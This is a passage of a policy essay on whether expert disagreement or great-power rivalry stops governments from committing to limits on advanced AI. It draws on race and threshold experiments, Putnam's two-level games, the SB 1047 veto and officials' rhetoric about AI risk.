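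States also choose repeatedly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a game in which each player chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Unsafe development always scored higher in the round (2.4 rather than 1 against a safe rival, and 2 rather than 0.6 against an unsafe one), but it added to the risk of disaster. Over the whole race, two players who always chose safe development could expect 59 each. Two who always chose unsafe development could expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so they did worse than the safe pair only if the risk of disaster exceeded about 13%.

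In the experiment, players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. Restraint between equals might therefore fail as soon as one of them gained a visible lead. However, only the reckless player risked disaster in this game, so the experiment does not test how people behave when one player's recklessness can ruin both.

### Agreeing while believing different things

Governments can sign an agreement without settling whose theory is right. The economists Frankel and Rockett (1988), in *International Macroeconomic Policy Coordination When Policymakers Do Not Agree*, studied governments that believe different models of the world economy. Their working-paper version, *International Macroeconomic Policy Coordination When Policy-Makers Disagree on the Model* (1986), explains how a deal comes about. The United States and Europe each want healthy output and a particular trade balance. Each would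 like to expand its money supply but holds back because it fears that expanding alone would upset its trade balance. If they expand together, each expects to be better off according to its own model.

The deal may not help, because both governments' models may be wrong. Frankel and Rockett tested combinations of eight leading economic models, using each in turn as what the United States believed, what the other industrialised countries believed and what was true. Of the 512 combinations, monetary coordination improved American welfare in 289 and reduced it in 206. When the governments could also coordinate public spending, American welfare improved in 183 combinations and fell in 228. The published article used ten models, and monetary coordination helped the United States in just over half of the combinations (546 of 1,000).

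These results come from calculations rather than real negotiations. The calculations give every combination equal weight, although some models are surely better than others, and assume that governments do not learn from each other's disagreement. In an earlier paper on the same problem with two policy authorities, Frankel found that bargaining raised welfare in 819 of 1,210 combinations, about two-thirds. He still concluded that disagreement about the true model might be a more serious obstacle to successful coordination than the lack of an institution to enforce agreements.

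Two governments could agree to limit autonomous hacking agents for unrelated reasons. Washington might fear criminals, while Beijing might fear losing political control. Even an agreement that both signed willingly could be badly designed and make matters worse, for example by slowing careful laboratories and failing to cover careless ones.

The parallel is imperfect because the economists who disagreed about monetary policy were advising governments that all wanted prosperity and expected to gain from coordination. A government that thinks loss of control is impossible expects to gain nothing from preventing it. It might still sign an agreement in return for something else it values, such as access to chips, without seeing the danger as shared.

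### Experiments with an uncertain threshold

Economists have tested in the lab how groups respond when they know that a catastrophe is possible but not what it takes to avoid it. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports an experiment with 500 students in Germany, divided into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Each chip a student bought paid €0.05 to every member of the group. Every member lost €15 unless the group bought enough chips to reach a threshold. The students first announced non-binding pledges, then decided how many chips to buy.

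The average threshold was always 150 chips, but some groups knew the exact number and others knew only a range. Theory predicted that cooperation would fail once the range became wider than about 16 chips. Suppose everyone else contributes a fair share of the amount needed for complete safety. A student who buys one expensive chip fewer saves €1 and forgoes €0.05, a net saving of €0.95. With a range of *r* chips, leaving out that chip raises the chance of catastrophe by 1/*r*, and so costs the student €15/*r* on average. Buying the chip is worthwhile only if

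15/*r* ≥ 0.95, so *r* ≤ 15.8.

Barrett and Dannenberg's results changed sharply at about that point:

| Chips needed | Groups sure of avoiding catastrophe, out of 10 | Students who contributed at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 condition still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. When the range was just five chips wider at each end, no group avoided it, and many more students broke their pledges. A modest reduction in uncertainty may therefore achieve nothing until uncertainty falls below the dividing line.

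By contrast, uncertainty about the size of the loss did not affect cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's earlier work. This suggests that governments could cooperate despite a dispute over whether an uncontrolled AI would kill millions or everyone. A dispute over how capable a system must be before it becomes dangerous would hinder cooperation more, because no state would know where it had to stop.

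*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* describes a related experiment, in which uncertainty did the most harm when players did not know how likely each possible threshold was. AI presents a similar situation, because nobody can state such probabilities with authority. Groups did better when members shared the burden fairly and signalled early that they would contribute.

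A warning that arrives during the game can help if it is precise enough. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, gave 240 people $40 each and had them play in groups of six for ten rounds. Each group had to pay in enough to reach a threshold, or its members would lose 90% of their remaining money. At first, some groups knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these groups learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132. Only the narrower warning encouraged cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, and it did not do so reliably. A vague alarm about AI might similarly fail to change what governments do, even if every expert endorsed it.

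None of these experiments reproduced the dispute over AI. The students who played differed in temperament but received the same instructions, so they all knew that the threshold existed and that everyone else had been told so. Rival governments may disagree about whether any threshold exists. The experiments show how uncertainty can stop people from cooperating even when they already recognise a common danger, and a real dispute about the danger would probably make cooperation even harder. Governments can compensate in ways the students could not, including through inspections, trade penalties and years of negotiation.

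### When not knowing helps

Uncertainty about who will gain from an agreement can also make it easier to reach. Suppose an agreement to slow AI would leave the country that turns out to be ahead 4 units worse off, and the one that turns out to be behind 6 units better off. While each country thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind, each expects to gain ½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = 1 unit, so both sign. If they learn which of them is ahead before signing, the leader refuses because it would lose 4 units.

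*International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Na and Shin, 1998) models three countries that benefit unequally from reducing pollution. All three can form a stable agreement if they negotiate before learning who will benefit most, but at most two will if they negotiate afterwards. Better science can therefore reduce cooperation if it arrives before countries sign an agreement.

Finus and Pintassilgo (2010), in a paper also titled *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, found that the case against learning weakens when countries are uncertain only about how large the benefits will be, not about who will receive them. It also weakens when the winners can compensate the losers. In the illustration above, the country behind could pay the leader 5 to sign, leaving both 1 better off. Finus and Pintassilgo found that such payments can even turn differences between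 countries into an advantage.

With AI, it may be too late to benefit from this kind of ignorance. When Trump warned in September that regulation would help China overtake the United States, he assumed that the United States was ahead. If it is, a freeze would preserve its lead, so Beijing has a reason to object whatever it thinks of the danger. But neither government can know whose companies, workers or armed forces AI will favour most over several decades, so rules that take effect later may be easier to accept than an immediate freeze.

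Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence may also help. When Roussel and colleagues double the technological uncertainty in their model, the harm a catastrophe must threaten before an evenly matched state pauses falls from about 1.6 to 0.8 times the value of a safe victory if its rival pauses, and from about 8.9 to 2.2 times if its rival races. Racing is less tempting when it is less likely to decide the contest. Scepticism can therefore help or hinder cooperation. Scientists who persuade governments that an all-out effort might not produce superintelligence give them less reason to race, while those who persuade them that it would be easy to control give them more.

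## Does expert dissent stop governments from committing?

People who blame expert dissent for the lack of binding agreements on AI usually rely on an argument like this:

1. Governments need experts to agree before they can justify a costly commitment at home.
2. Visible dissent lowers support for the commitment among legislators and the public.
3. Experts disagree widely and visibly about misalignment.
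4. Governments will therefore not commit themselves to costly measures against it.

The surveys and the public quarrels between famous scientists leave little doubt that experts visibly disagree. But they may look more divided than they are, because nobody has the job of finding out what they agree on. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues that AI lacks a way of forming scientific consensus on policy, and that the NeurIPS conference should try to provide one using lessons from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It rejects the objection that AI researchers disagree too much for this to work. The claims about what governments need and how the public reacts are much less certain than the claim that experts disagree.

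### Epistemic communities

The political scientist Peter Haas wrote the best-known account of how experts bring governments together. His *Introduction* (1992) to a journal issue on the subject defines an epistemic community as a network of recognised experts who share values that motivate their work, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical policy goal. Members can come from different disciplines.

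In Haas's account, these experts gain influence because officials are often unsure what their country's interests are. When a crisis or discovery creates a problem whose consequences officials cannot work out alone, they turn to specialists. The specialists explain the problem's causes and the probable effects of each response, and officials infer from this what their country stands to lose. If members of the same network advise several governments, those governments start to want compatible things. The network's influence lasts longer when its members take jobs in ministries and international organisations.

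AI researchers as a whole do not fit the definition of an epistemic community, whose members must share standards of proof, among other things. The adversarial collaboration showed that worried and sceptical participants apply different standards. The worried scientists might qualify by themselves, but officials who consult them can easily find equally eminent people who disagree.

Haas also writes that when experts split into factions, governments tend to settle issues "less on their technical merits than on their political ones". This is weaker than the claim that governments will not commit. If governments decide on political grounds, the outcome depends on who wants the commitment and how powerful they are, and a government might sign for reasons that have little to do with the science.

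Divided experts still had a large effect on nuclear arms control. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits an American epistemic community with a key role in spreading the idea of arms control internationally. This community consisted of several factions that shared enough common ground to oppose the same rivals. Strategists could disagree about how likely a nuclear war was and still agree that certain weapons made one more likely. AI scientists would need some similar common ground but would not need to agree on a risk estimate.

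Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most research on epistemic communities looked narrowly at groups of scientists, one case at a time. This limits the evidence for both sides of this argument, because a single case can show how experts influenced a decision but not how often governments make commitments without them.

### Negotiating abroad and at home

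A leader who wants an international agreement has to satisfy both a foreign partner and enough people at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, calls this a two-level game. The leaders first negotiate a tentative agreement, and then each must get it approved at home. Approval can mean a vote in parliament or just the cooperation of ministries, companies or the armed forces, so the model also applies to countries without competitive elections, such as China.

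Putnam calls the agreements that would win approval in a country its win-set. Two countries can reach an agreement only if their win-sets overlap. Expert dissent could shrink a win-set by giving domestic opponents respectable scientists to quote, and the most demanding agreements would probably lose approval first.

How much this matters depends on how close the vote is. The US Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, which is 67 votes if all 100 senators take part. Suppose a public quarrel among scientists costs a treaty five votes:

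- with 70 supporters before the quarrel, the treaty now fails with 65;
- with 85, it still passes with 80;
- with 50, it would have failed anyway.

Even a modest effect of dissent could therefore be decisive, but only for an agreement that already had almost exactly the support it needed.

Putnam's main example also shows that leaders can make costly promises while their advisers are divided. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy by an extra 1% of national income, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7% growth, and the United States promised to stop holding down domestic oil prices. People disagreed about whether German and Japanese thrift or American energy policy was more to blame for the world's economic trouble. But a powerful minority in each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and the summit helped that minority win. The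 German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately favoured the stimulus but pretended to be reluctant until the end.

An AI agreement could come about as the Bonn deal did, if worried officials in Washington and Beijing each used the other country's offer to argue against sceptical colleagues. Putnam thinks the Bonn deal also required such domestic support. A foreign offer would not help if nearly everyone with power considered the danger imaginary.

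### Experiments on dissent

The most direct experimental support for the claim about public opinion comes from research on environmental policy. In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) gave 1,000 Americans different information about how much scientists agreed on an environmental problem. Even modest dissent reduced support for dealing with the problem, whatever the respondents' social and economic background. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate, which suggests they had assumed that almost all scientists agreed. If so, support would return to that level only if sceptics voiced almost no dissent, and raising agreement from, say, 60% to 80% of scientists would not be enough.

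Survey evidence supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. In a nationally representative American survey from March 2012, McCright and colleagues (2013) found that people who thought climate scientists agreed were more likely to support action on climate change. Respondents' politics also affected how much agreement they perceived, so some people may have opposed climate action first and then concluded that the science was unsettled.

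Telling people about a scientific consensus has little effect on what they want governments to do. In a test with 10,527 people in 27 countries, a message that scientists agree on human-caused climate change improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about that agreement by 0.47 standard deviations. It raised their own belief in climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations and their worry by about 0.05, and had no direct effect on their support for public action. The test measured the effect of a consensus message, not of dissent, so it does not contradict Aklin and Urpelainen. But it does suggest that agreement among scientists would increase public support for government action less than they might hope.

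People also seem to give little weight to a dissenter's motives. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* reports experiments in which an expert's disagreement lowered people's trust in scientists and their belief in a scientific claim, by almost the same amount whether or not the expert had a vested interest. LeCun's scepticism would therefore probably influence people about as much even if they knew he had founded a company with a rival approach to AI.

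Millner and Ollivier (2015) argue that politicians are unlikely to be able to support policies that conflict with what most voters believe. They also show that those beliefs can shift without a comparable change in scientists' basic understanding, as when the share of Americans who thought the climate had been warming fell from 78% in July 2006 to 57% in October 2009.

### Conflicting messages about AI

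Experiments on AI are fewer and mostly less careful. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes informal polls of about 570 Americans. Respondents estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, read one argument for the danger, and then estimated it again. In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments. Afterwards 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. If the 28 people who changed their answer had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 80 such polls.

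In the largest round, which included no counterarguments, 20% of people raised their estimates and 15% lowered them. Mentioning counterarguments therefore seems to have turned a slight rise into a clear fall. But AI Impacts ran the rounds one after another rather than assigning people to them at random, and the counterarguments did not come from named experts. Some answers also looked like noise, since a dummy argument consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production ranked third most compelling.

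The argument from expert opinion was the least successful at raising estimates. Participants were told that experts saw a substantial chance of human extinction, for example 5%. The median participant's initial estimate was 11%, so many people probably found the experts' figure reassuring. Greater agreement among scientists would not necessarily make the public more worried, because scientists might agree on a lower estimate than the public's current one.

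Hearing about AI risk in person may have a different effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that after the Harvard discussion of existential risk, 60% of attendees who had known little about the subject raised their estimates of the risk and none lowered them. The self-described experts who changed their minds all became less worried. The sample was small, and people who choose to attend such an event may be unusually open to persuasion.

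More careful work has examined agreement about AI's benefits. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments. Messages about a scientific consensus raised support for AI research, but only indirectly, by making people think that scientists agreed, which made them more favourable and hopeful. Agreement about danger might work similarly, although fear does not always affect people as hope does. None of these AI studies randomly varied what people were told about how far scientists agree on loss of control. An experiment that did so would be the most useful one for judging the argument.

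### Opinion polls and legislators

Visible expert dissent has not destroyed support for regulating AI among Americans, most of whom want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86% of 1,007 likely voters surveyed in June wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until it was proved safe. The last two organisations campaign on the issue, but Annenberg, a university centre, also found majority support for stronger regulation.

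Support might be even higher if scientists agreed, so these polls do not rule out an effect from dissent. It is also easier to tell a pollster that one wants a pause than to accept slower growth or a Chinese lead in exchange. But the polls do show that the public can support a pause while scientists openly disagree, so low public support is a poor explanation for the American government's reluctance to commit.

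Voters may also care too little about extinction to push for a treaty, whatever experts think. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. A politician could reasonably conclude that voters would reward action on children's chatbots much more readily than a treaty on loss of control.

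Legislators respond to stories as well as to expert information. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI policy. Compared with emails about the organisation's background, those containing expert information increased engagement by 28%, and those containing a story by 34%. Engaging with an email is much easier than voting for a costly law, and the study did not test how legislators respond when experts disagree. Still, it suggests that a vivid account of an accident could get legislators' attention even if scientists disagreed about what the accident meant.

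### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024, California's Senate Bill 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, became a test of whether expert dissent stops governments from committing. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, and it would have created a state body to oversee them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), it would also have required companies to be able to turn off the models they directly controlled.

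The bill divided the same scientists who disagree about extinction. Hinton and Bengio supported it, while LeCun, Ng and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Hinton called for "legislation with real teeth" in a statement released by Senator Scott Wiener's office. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill despite the dispute, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

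Newsom's (2024) veto message does not mention disagreement among scientists. He objected mainly to the bill's design. The bill selected models by their cost and the computation used to train them, so he argued that it could miss smaller models that were equally dangerous and give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to basic uses of a large model, even in settings that weren't risky. Restricting innovation worried him too, and he began by pointing out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

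In the message, Newsom also rejected the conclusion sceptics would have wanted. He disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve" and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Dissent may still have influenced the decision indirectly. Newsom insisted that regulation be "based on empirical evidence and science", which resembles the sceptics' complaint that the case for catastrophic risk is too theoretical. On the day of the veto, he also announced a group of experts, including Li, to advise the state. If experts had agreed with each other, he would have found it harder to present the veto as the scientific choice.

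Commercial interests explain the veto at least as well. The California Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom and said the bill would have put the state's position as the global hub of innovation at "tremendous risk" (CalChamber, 2024). In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the commentator thezvi notes the heavy lobbying and thinks Newsom did what seemed best for a future presidential campaign. He does not believe that Newsom really considered the bill too narrow. Narrowness is an odd reason to prefer no law, since a rule covering only the largest models could be extended later. But thezvi has no direct evidence of Newsom's motives, and a governor could sincerely dislike both the bill's design and its cost.

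If dissent is mainly an excuse, one might have expected Newsom to use it, since famous scientists had publicly attacked the bill. He relied on other objections instead. A politician who opposes a measure for economic reasons evidently has plenty of other respectable arguments, so ending the scientific dispute might not have saved the bill.

A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Scientists still disagreed, so the burden on companies seems to have mattered more than dissent, though lighter rules may also need less scientific agreement to justify them. The case offers little evidence about rivalry between states, because California was not asking China for anything in return.

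### The explanation from state interests

The strongest alternative explanation is that states compete for power, would refuse to hold back even if every expert agreed, and use scientific dissent as an excuse. Advanced AI could bring military superiority and enormous wealth, and a government cannot easily check whether its rival is secretly continuing to develop it. In the two-state example, when the advantage of being the only one racing was large enough, each state raced if its rival did, however high it estimated the risk.

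Climate policy gives this view considerable support. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that spared developing countries new limits or would seriously harm the American economy. The senators' conditions concerned competitors and costs, not whether the climate was warming. Scientific agreement has since become much stronger, but the United States has twice left the Paris Agreement. Expert agreement was not enough to keep the United States committed, and Adler's account of arms control suggests that governments can commit without full expert agreement.

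Haas and Putnam give further reasons for suspicion. Haas allows that leaders may accept technical advice only when it serves aims they already have, and concedes that the international distribution of power limits what experts can achieve. Putnam notes that a negotiator can gain by claiming that domestic opposition makes a concession impossible, and may pass off unwillingness as inability. A leader who says "our scientists are divided" can refuse to commit without admitting to wanting the lead in AI. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), which is otherwise hopeful about scientific cooperation, warns that policymakers can reframe expert advice or blame it to suit their politics.

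This explanation's weak point is its assumption that states know their interests before they consult anyone. If Katzke and Futerman are right, a government would have much less reason to race once its scientists convinced it that it could not control the result. Dissent could keep scientists from convincing it, and so help sustain the rivalry that supposedly makes dissent irrelevant. Even if dissent is only an excuse, it can matter, because a leader without it has to give voters and foreign partners a less respectable reason for refusing to commit.

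### What would distinguish the two explanations

The two explanations predict different behaviour when either expert opinion or the strategic situation changes while the other stays the same.

| Observation | Prediction if dissent is the main obstacle | Prediction if rivalry is the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Experts come to agree on the danger, and the rivalry remains as intense | Governments accept costlier commitments | Governments still refuse, but give other reasons |
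| Experts remain divided, and cheating becomes easy to detect | Governments still refuse | Governments become more willing to commit |
| Experts agree on a measure that would cost one state its lead | Both states accept it | The leading state refuses |
| Experts disagree about a measure that leaves the balance of power unchanged | Governments refuse | Governments may accept it |

The most informative case would be experts coming to agree while the rivalry continued, but the cause of their agreement would matter. A deadly accident might persuade sceptical scientists, but it would also frighten leaders directly, so a treaty signed afterwards would not show that scientific agreement had led to it. A laboratory result that convinced specialists but attracted little public attention would be a better test. Records of private meetings would also help, because if officials had decided to refuse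 before they asked about the science, their later appeals to dissent would look like an excuse.

If governments still refused to commit after experts agreed, the refusal would be harder to interpret, because dissent and rivalry might each be enough to block a commitment. Dissent could have been a real obstacle even if ending it changed nothing while the rivalry lasted. States that are not racing each other for the lead in AI would therefore be useful to study, and the European Union's members come fairly close. In 2024 they adopted the AI Act, which obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, although scientists were just as divided in Europe as elsewhere. Dissent alone did not prevent that commitment, but most of the companies it restricted were American.

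## How governments have used the disagreement

A government that says it must wait because scientists disagree may sincerely want better evidence first, since costly rules can do real harm if the evidence behind them is weak. Another government may have already rejected the rules, usually because of their cost, and cite the disagreement because doubt sounds more respectable than self-interest. This strategic use of doubt can be hard to distinguish from sincere caution, partly because officials readily believe in an uncertainty that suits them.

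### Three tests

Outsiders cannot see an official's motives, but they can ask three questions about what the government does:

1. Does it say what evidence would be enough for it to act?
2. Does it fund the search for that evidence?
3. Does it apply the same standard of proof to other dangers?

The questions about evidence matter because waiting makes sense only if it is likely to produce an answer. Suppose a rule costs 10 and would prevent a harm of 100, and there is a 20% chance that the danger is real. Adopting the rule at once brings an expected gain of 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. Now suppose the government waits a year for a study that will settle the matter, and that an amount *h* of the harm becomes unavoidable in the meantime if the danger is real. The government then pays for the rule only if it needs it, and its expected gain is

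0.2 × (100 − *h* − 10) = 18 − 0.2*h*.

Waiting is better as long as *h* is below 40. But if nobody carries out the study, or no result would change the government's mind, the government learns nothing useful by waiting. And if an irreversible catastrophe could happen within the year, *h* may be well above 40.

American policy after the attacks of September 2001 illustrates how a government can demand different levels of certainty about different dangers. The journalist Ron Suskind reported that if there was even a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, Vice President Dick Cheney wanted the government to respond as if it were certain. The same administration cited incomplete science when it refused to limit greenhouse gases. A government can apply a double standard in good faith, since one precaution may cost far more than another, but it should be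 able to explain the difference.

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, set a nearly ideal example of honest caution in a speech on 26 October 2023. He told the public that some experts thought AI would never threaten humanity, but argued that the possible consequences were serious enough to prepare for anyway. He declined to rush into regulation, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He announced a government institute to test advanced models, but did not say which test results would lead to a law.

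### Acid rain and the Kyoto Protocol

During the 1980s, Canada pressed the United States to cut sulphur dioxide emissions from its power stations, which were causing acid rain that damaged Canadian lakes. The Reagan administration answered that scientists did not understand the problem well enough. It did help fund research, including a ten-year federal programme that cost roughly half a billion dollars. In 1983, a panel of scientists appointed by the White House recommended that the country start reducing emissions without waiting for complete knowledge. In January 1984, the administration instead proposed to double its research spending and again put off any cuts.

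Congress required the cuts in 1990, before the research programme had published its final assessment. By then President George H. W. Bush had promised to act, and the Senate's Democratic majority had replaced a leader from coal-mining West Virginia with one from Maine, which suffered from acid rain. An agreement with Canada followed in March 1991. The delay ended because the politics changed. A large research budget is therefore weak evidence that a government's caution is honest, unless the government has also said which findings it would act on.

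The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 would have obliged rich countries to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. President George W. Bush rejected it in a letter to four senators on 13 March 2001, because it exempted most of the world, including China and India, and would harm the American economy. The letter also cited the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge" as a reason not to limit carbon dioxide from power stations. His administration then asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy reported in June that greenhouse gases were accumulating because of human activity and causing temperatures to rise. Within a week, Bush repeated his rejection of the protocol and offered more research.

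A year later the Republican pollster Frank Luntz advised the party to keep the lack of scientific certainty at the centre of the debate, because voters would change their views if they thought the science was settled. This is one of the clearest public examples of doubt being used as a strategy. But doubt was only a secondary reason for the Kyoto decision. Bush objected mainly to the cost and to the exemption for competitors, and he could have made both objections even if every scientist had agreed.

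### When demands for evidence delay a policy

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that AI could repeat this history. They consider evidence essential but object to requiring a lot of it before any regulation. They argue that the available evidence is skewed because companies choose what to disclose and because researchers can measure familiar harms more easily than unprecedented ones. They also note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more evidence to delay regulation.

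Their remedy is to begin with rules that produce evidence. They list 15 goals for regulators, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. They found that the United States, China, the European Union and four other countries could all do considerably more. Sceptics who want to see dangerous behaviour in real systems before they worry also have a reason to support such rules, though companies may fear that disclosure would help competitors or invite lawsuits.

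The usual reply is that premature rules also do harm. Scott Kupor, who co-chairs the US government's new "super intelligence" task force, told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that the worst mistake would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and write rules that have unintended consequences. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators had to add obligations for general-purpose models during negotiations.

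Excessive fear can also deprive people of a useful technology. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the White House's science adviser compares AI with nuclear power, whose promise he thinks the world abandoned for decades. This comparison has some support. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) estimated that Germany's decision to close nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly from air pollution by the coal plants that replaced the nuclear ones.

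Both sides have a point, for reasons the philosopher David Collingridge described in 1980. A new technology is easy to control, but it is hard to know what needs controlling. Once the harm is obvious, the technology is so entrenched that controlling it is expensive. Kupor's objection is strong against detailed limits on how developers build their models, but weaker against a duty to report incidents, which assumes very little about what the danger will turn out to be.

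### Citing the lack of consensus

Few of the governments that resisted international rules in 2025 and 2026 cited expert disagreement as their reason. Russia came closest. At a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, its representative said that "no one in the world fully understands all the risks" of AI. The representative added that roughly equal numbers of people saw AI mainly as an opportunity and mainly as a threat, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

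But Russia's stated objections to the council taking up AI were that the subject might fall outside the council's mandate and that Western states had too many of the seats. It resisted the discussion even though its representative had warned that an AI race could, like an arms race, "pose an existential risk to humanity's future".

Kratsios spoke at the same meeting and did not mention a scientific dispute. He listed "so-called 'existential risks'" with social equity and "climate catastrophism" as "ideological fixations", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Yoshua Bengio had just told the council that scientists did not know how to make AI reliably follow instructions, and that governments should plan for a loss of control even if its probability was small. Kratsios thanked him for the briefing but did not answer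 the argument.

In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios came closer to an argument about evidence when he contrasted "speculative risks" with "concrete opportunities". He said that focusing policy on such risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. The word "speculative" suggests that better evidence could change his mind, but he did not say what evidence would. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the administration opposes global governance partly out of scepticism about large-scale risks. If so, the sceptical scientists may have influenced American policy even though officials rarely cite them.

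### Choosing the reassuring expert

A government can also present one side's experts as if they spoke for everyone. On 14 September 2026, Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, during a live interview at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and the two agreed that there was too much alarm about AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump assured the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

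Chinese state media did something similar nine days later. The *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, published Chen Xin's *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* (2026), whose headline means that UN experts had refuted the AI "doomsday theory". The article quotes members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, who were speaking at an event in New York on 21 September, and none of their quoted remarks refutes the theory:

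- Joëlle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive, said that investing in research was important and that constantly stoking fear did not help much.
- Maria Ressa, a co-chair of the panel and a Nobel peace laureate, criticised both the people who expect total destruction and the people who think AI risk doesn't matter.
- Bengio, the other co-chair, distinguished what scientists know from what they can reasonably infer, and said that experts still disagree about the inferences.

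The article ends with Huang's 0% estimate from his CBS interview. A reader who saw only the headline would conclude that a UN body had dismissed the danger, and would not guess that one of its co-chairs is among the most prominent people warning about it. The newspaper did print Bengio's remark about disagreement. Most of the article's material came from the French news agency AFP. The headline could influence readers without any Chinese official endorsing it.

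### Attacking the people who warn

American officials have more often questioned the motives of people who warn about AI. At the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that when a large established company asks for safety regulation, governments should consider whether the regulation would benefit the public or only the company. On 14 October that year, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", where regulatory capture means an industry controlling the rules meant to restrain it. Basu reports that Sacks has also blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and that in September 2026 he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the new warnings were a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the elections.

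The suspicion about established companies is reasonable, but like Ng's similar complaint, it concerns particular rules and does not settle whether the danger is real.

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump wrote a series of posts calling the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and saying that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. He compared warnings about AI to those about climate change, which he also calls a hoax. Edelson (2026) reports in *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* that he mocked Amodei for pretending to be a "perfect little angel" and told "Conspiracy Theorists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware.

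One of Trump's arguments undermines Sacks's. ABC News reports that Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks's theory works only if the companies gain from the rules they request. If Trump is right that strict rules would ruin them, they are asking for rules against their own interests, which makes their warning more credible. They could still be hoping for rules weak enough to hurt only their competitors, but Trump did not make that argument.

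The administration has also disputed the warnings themselves. In August 2025 Sacks wrote that predictions of doom had wrongly assumed one AI model would rapidly improve itself and leave all others behind, whereas several companies' models had remained close together. Later events can confirm or refute this claim. Amodei's essay a year later gave AI's growing ability to build its successors as a reason to slow down, so the two men agree that self-improvement is important. On 21 September, Trump compared the warnings with earlier predictions that "We'll all be dead", according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). Failed predictions are a fair reason to distrust a warning only if the people now giving it made those predictions. In the persuasion tournament of 2022, the more worried AI experts forecast AI progress better than the less worried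 superforecasters.

### Offering research or talks in place of limits

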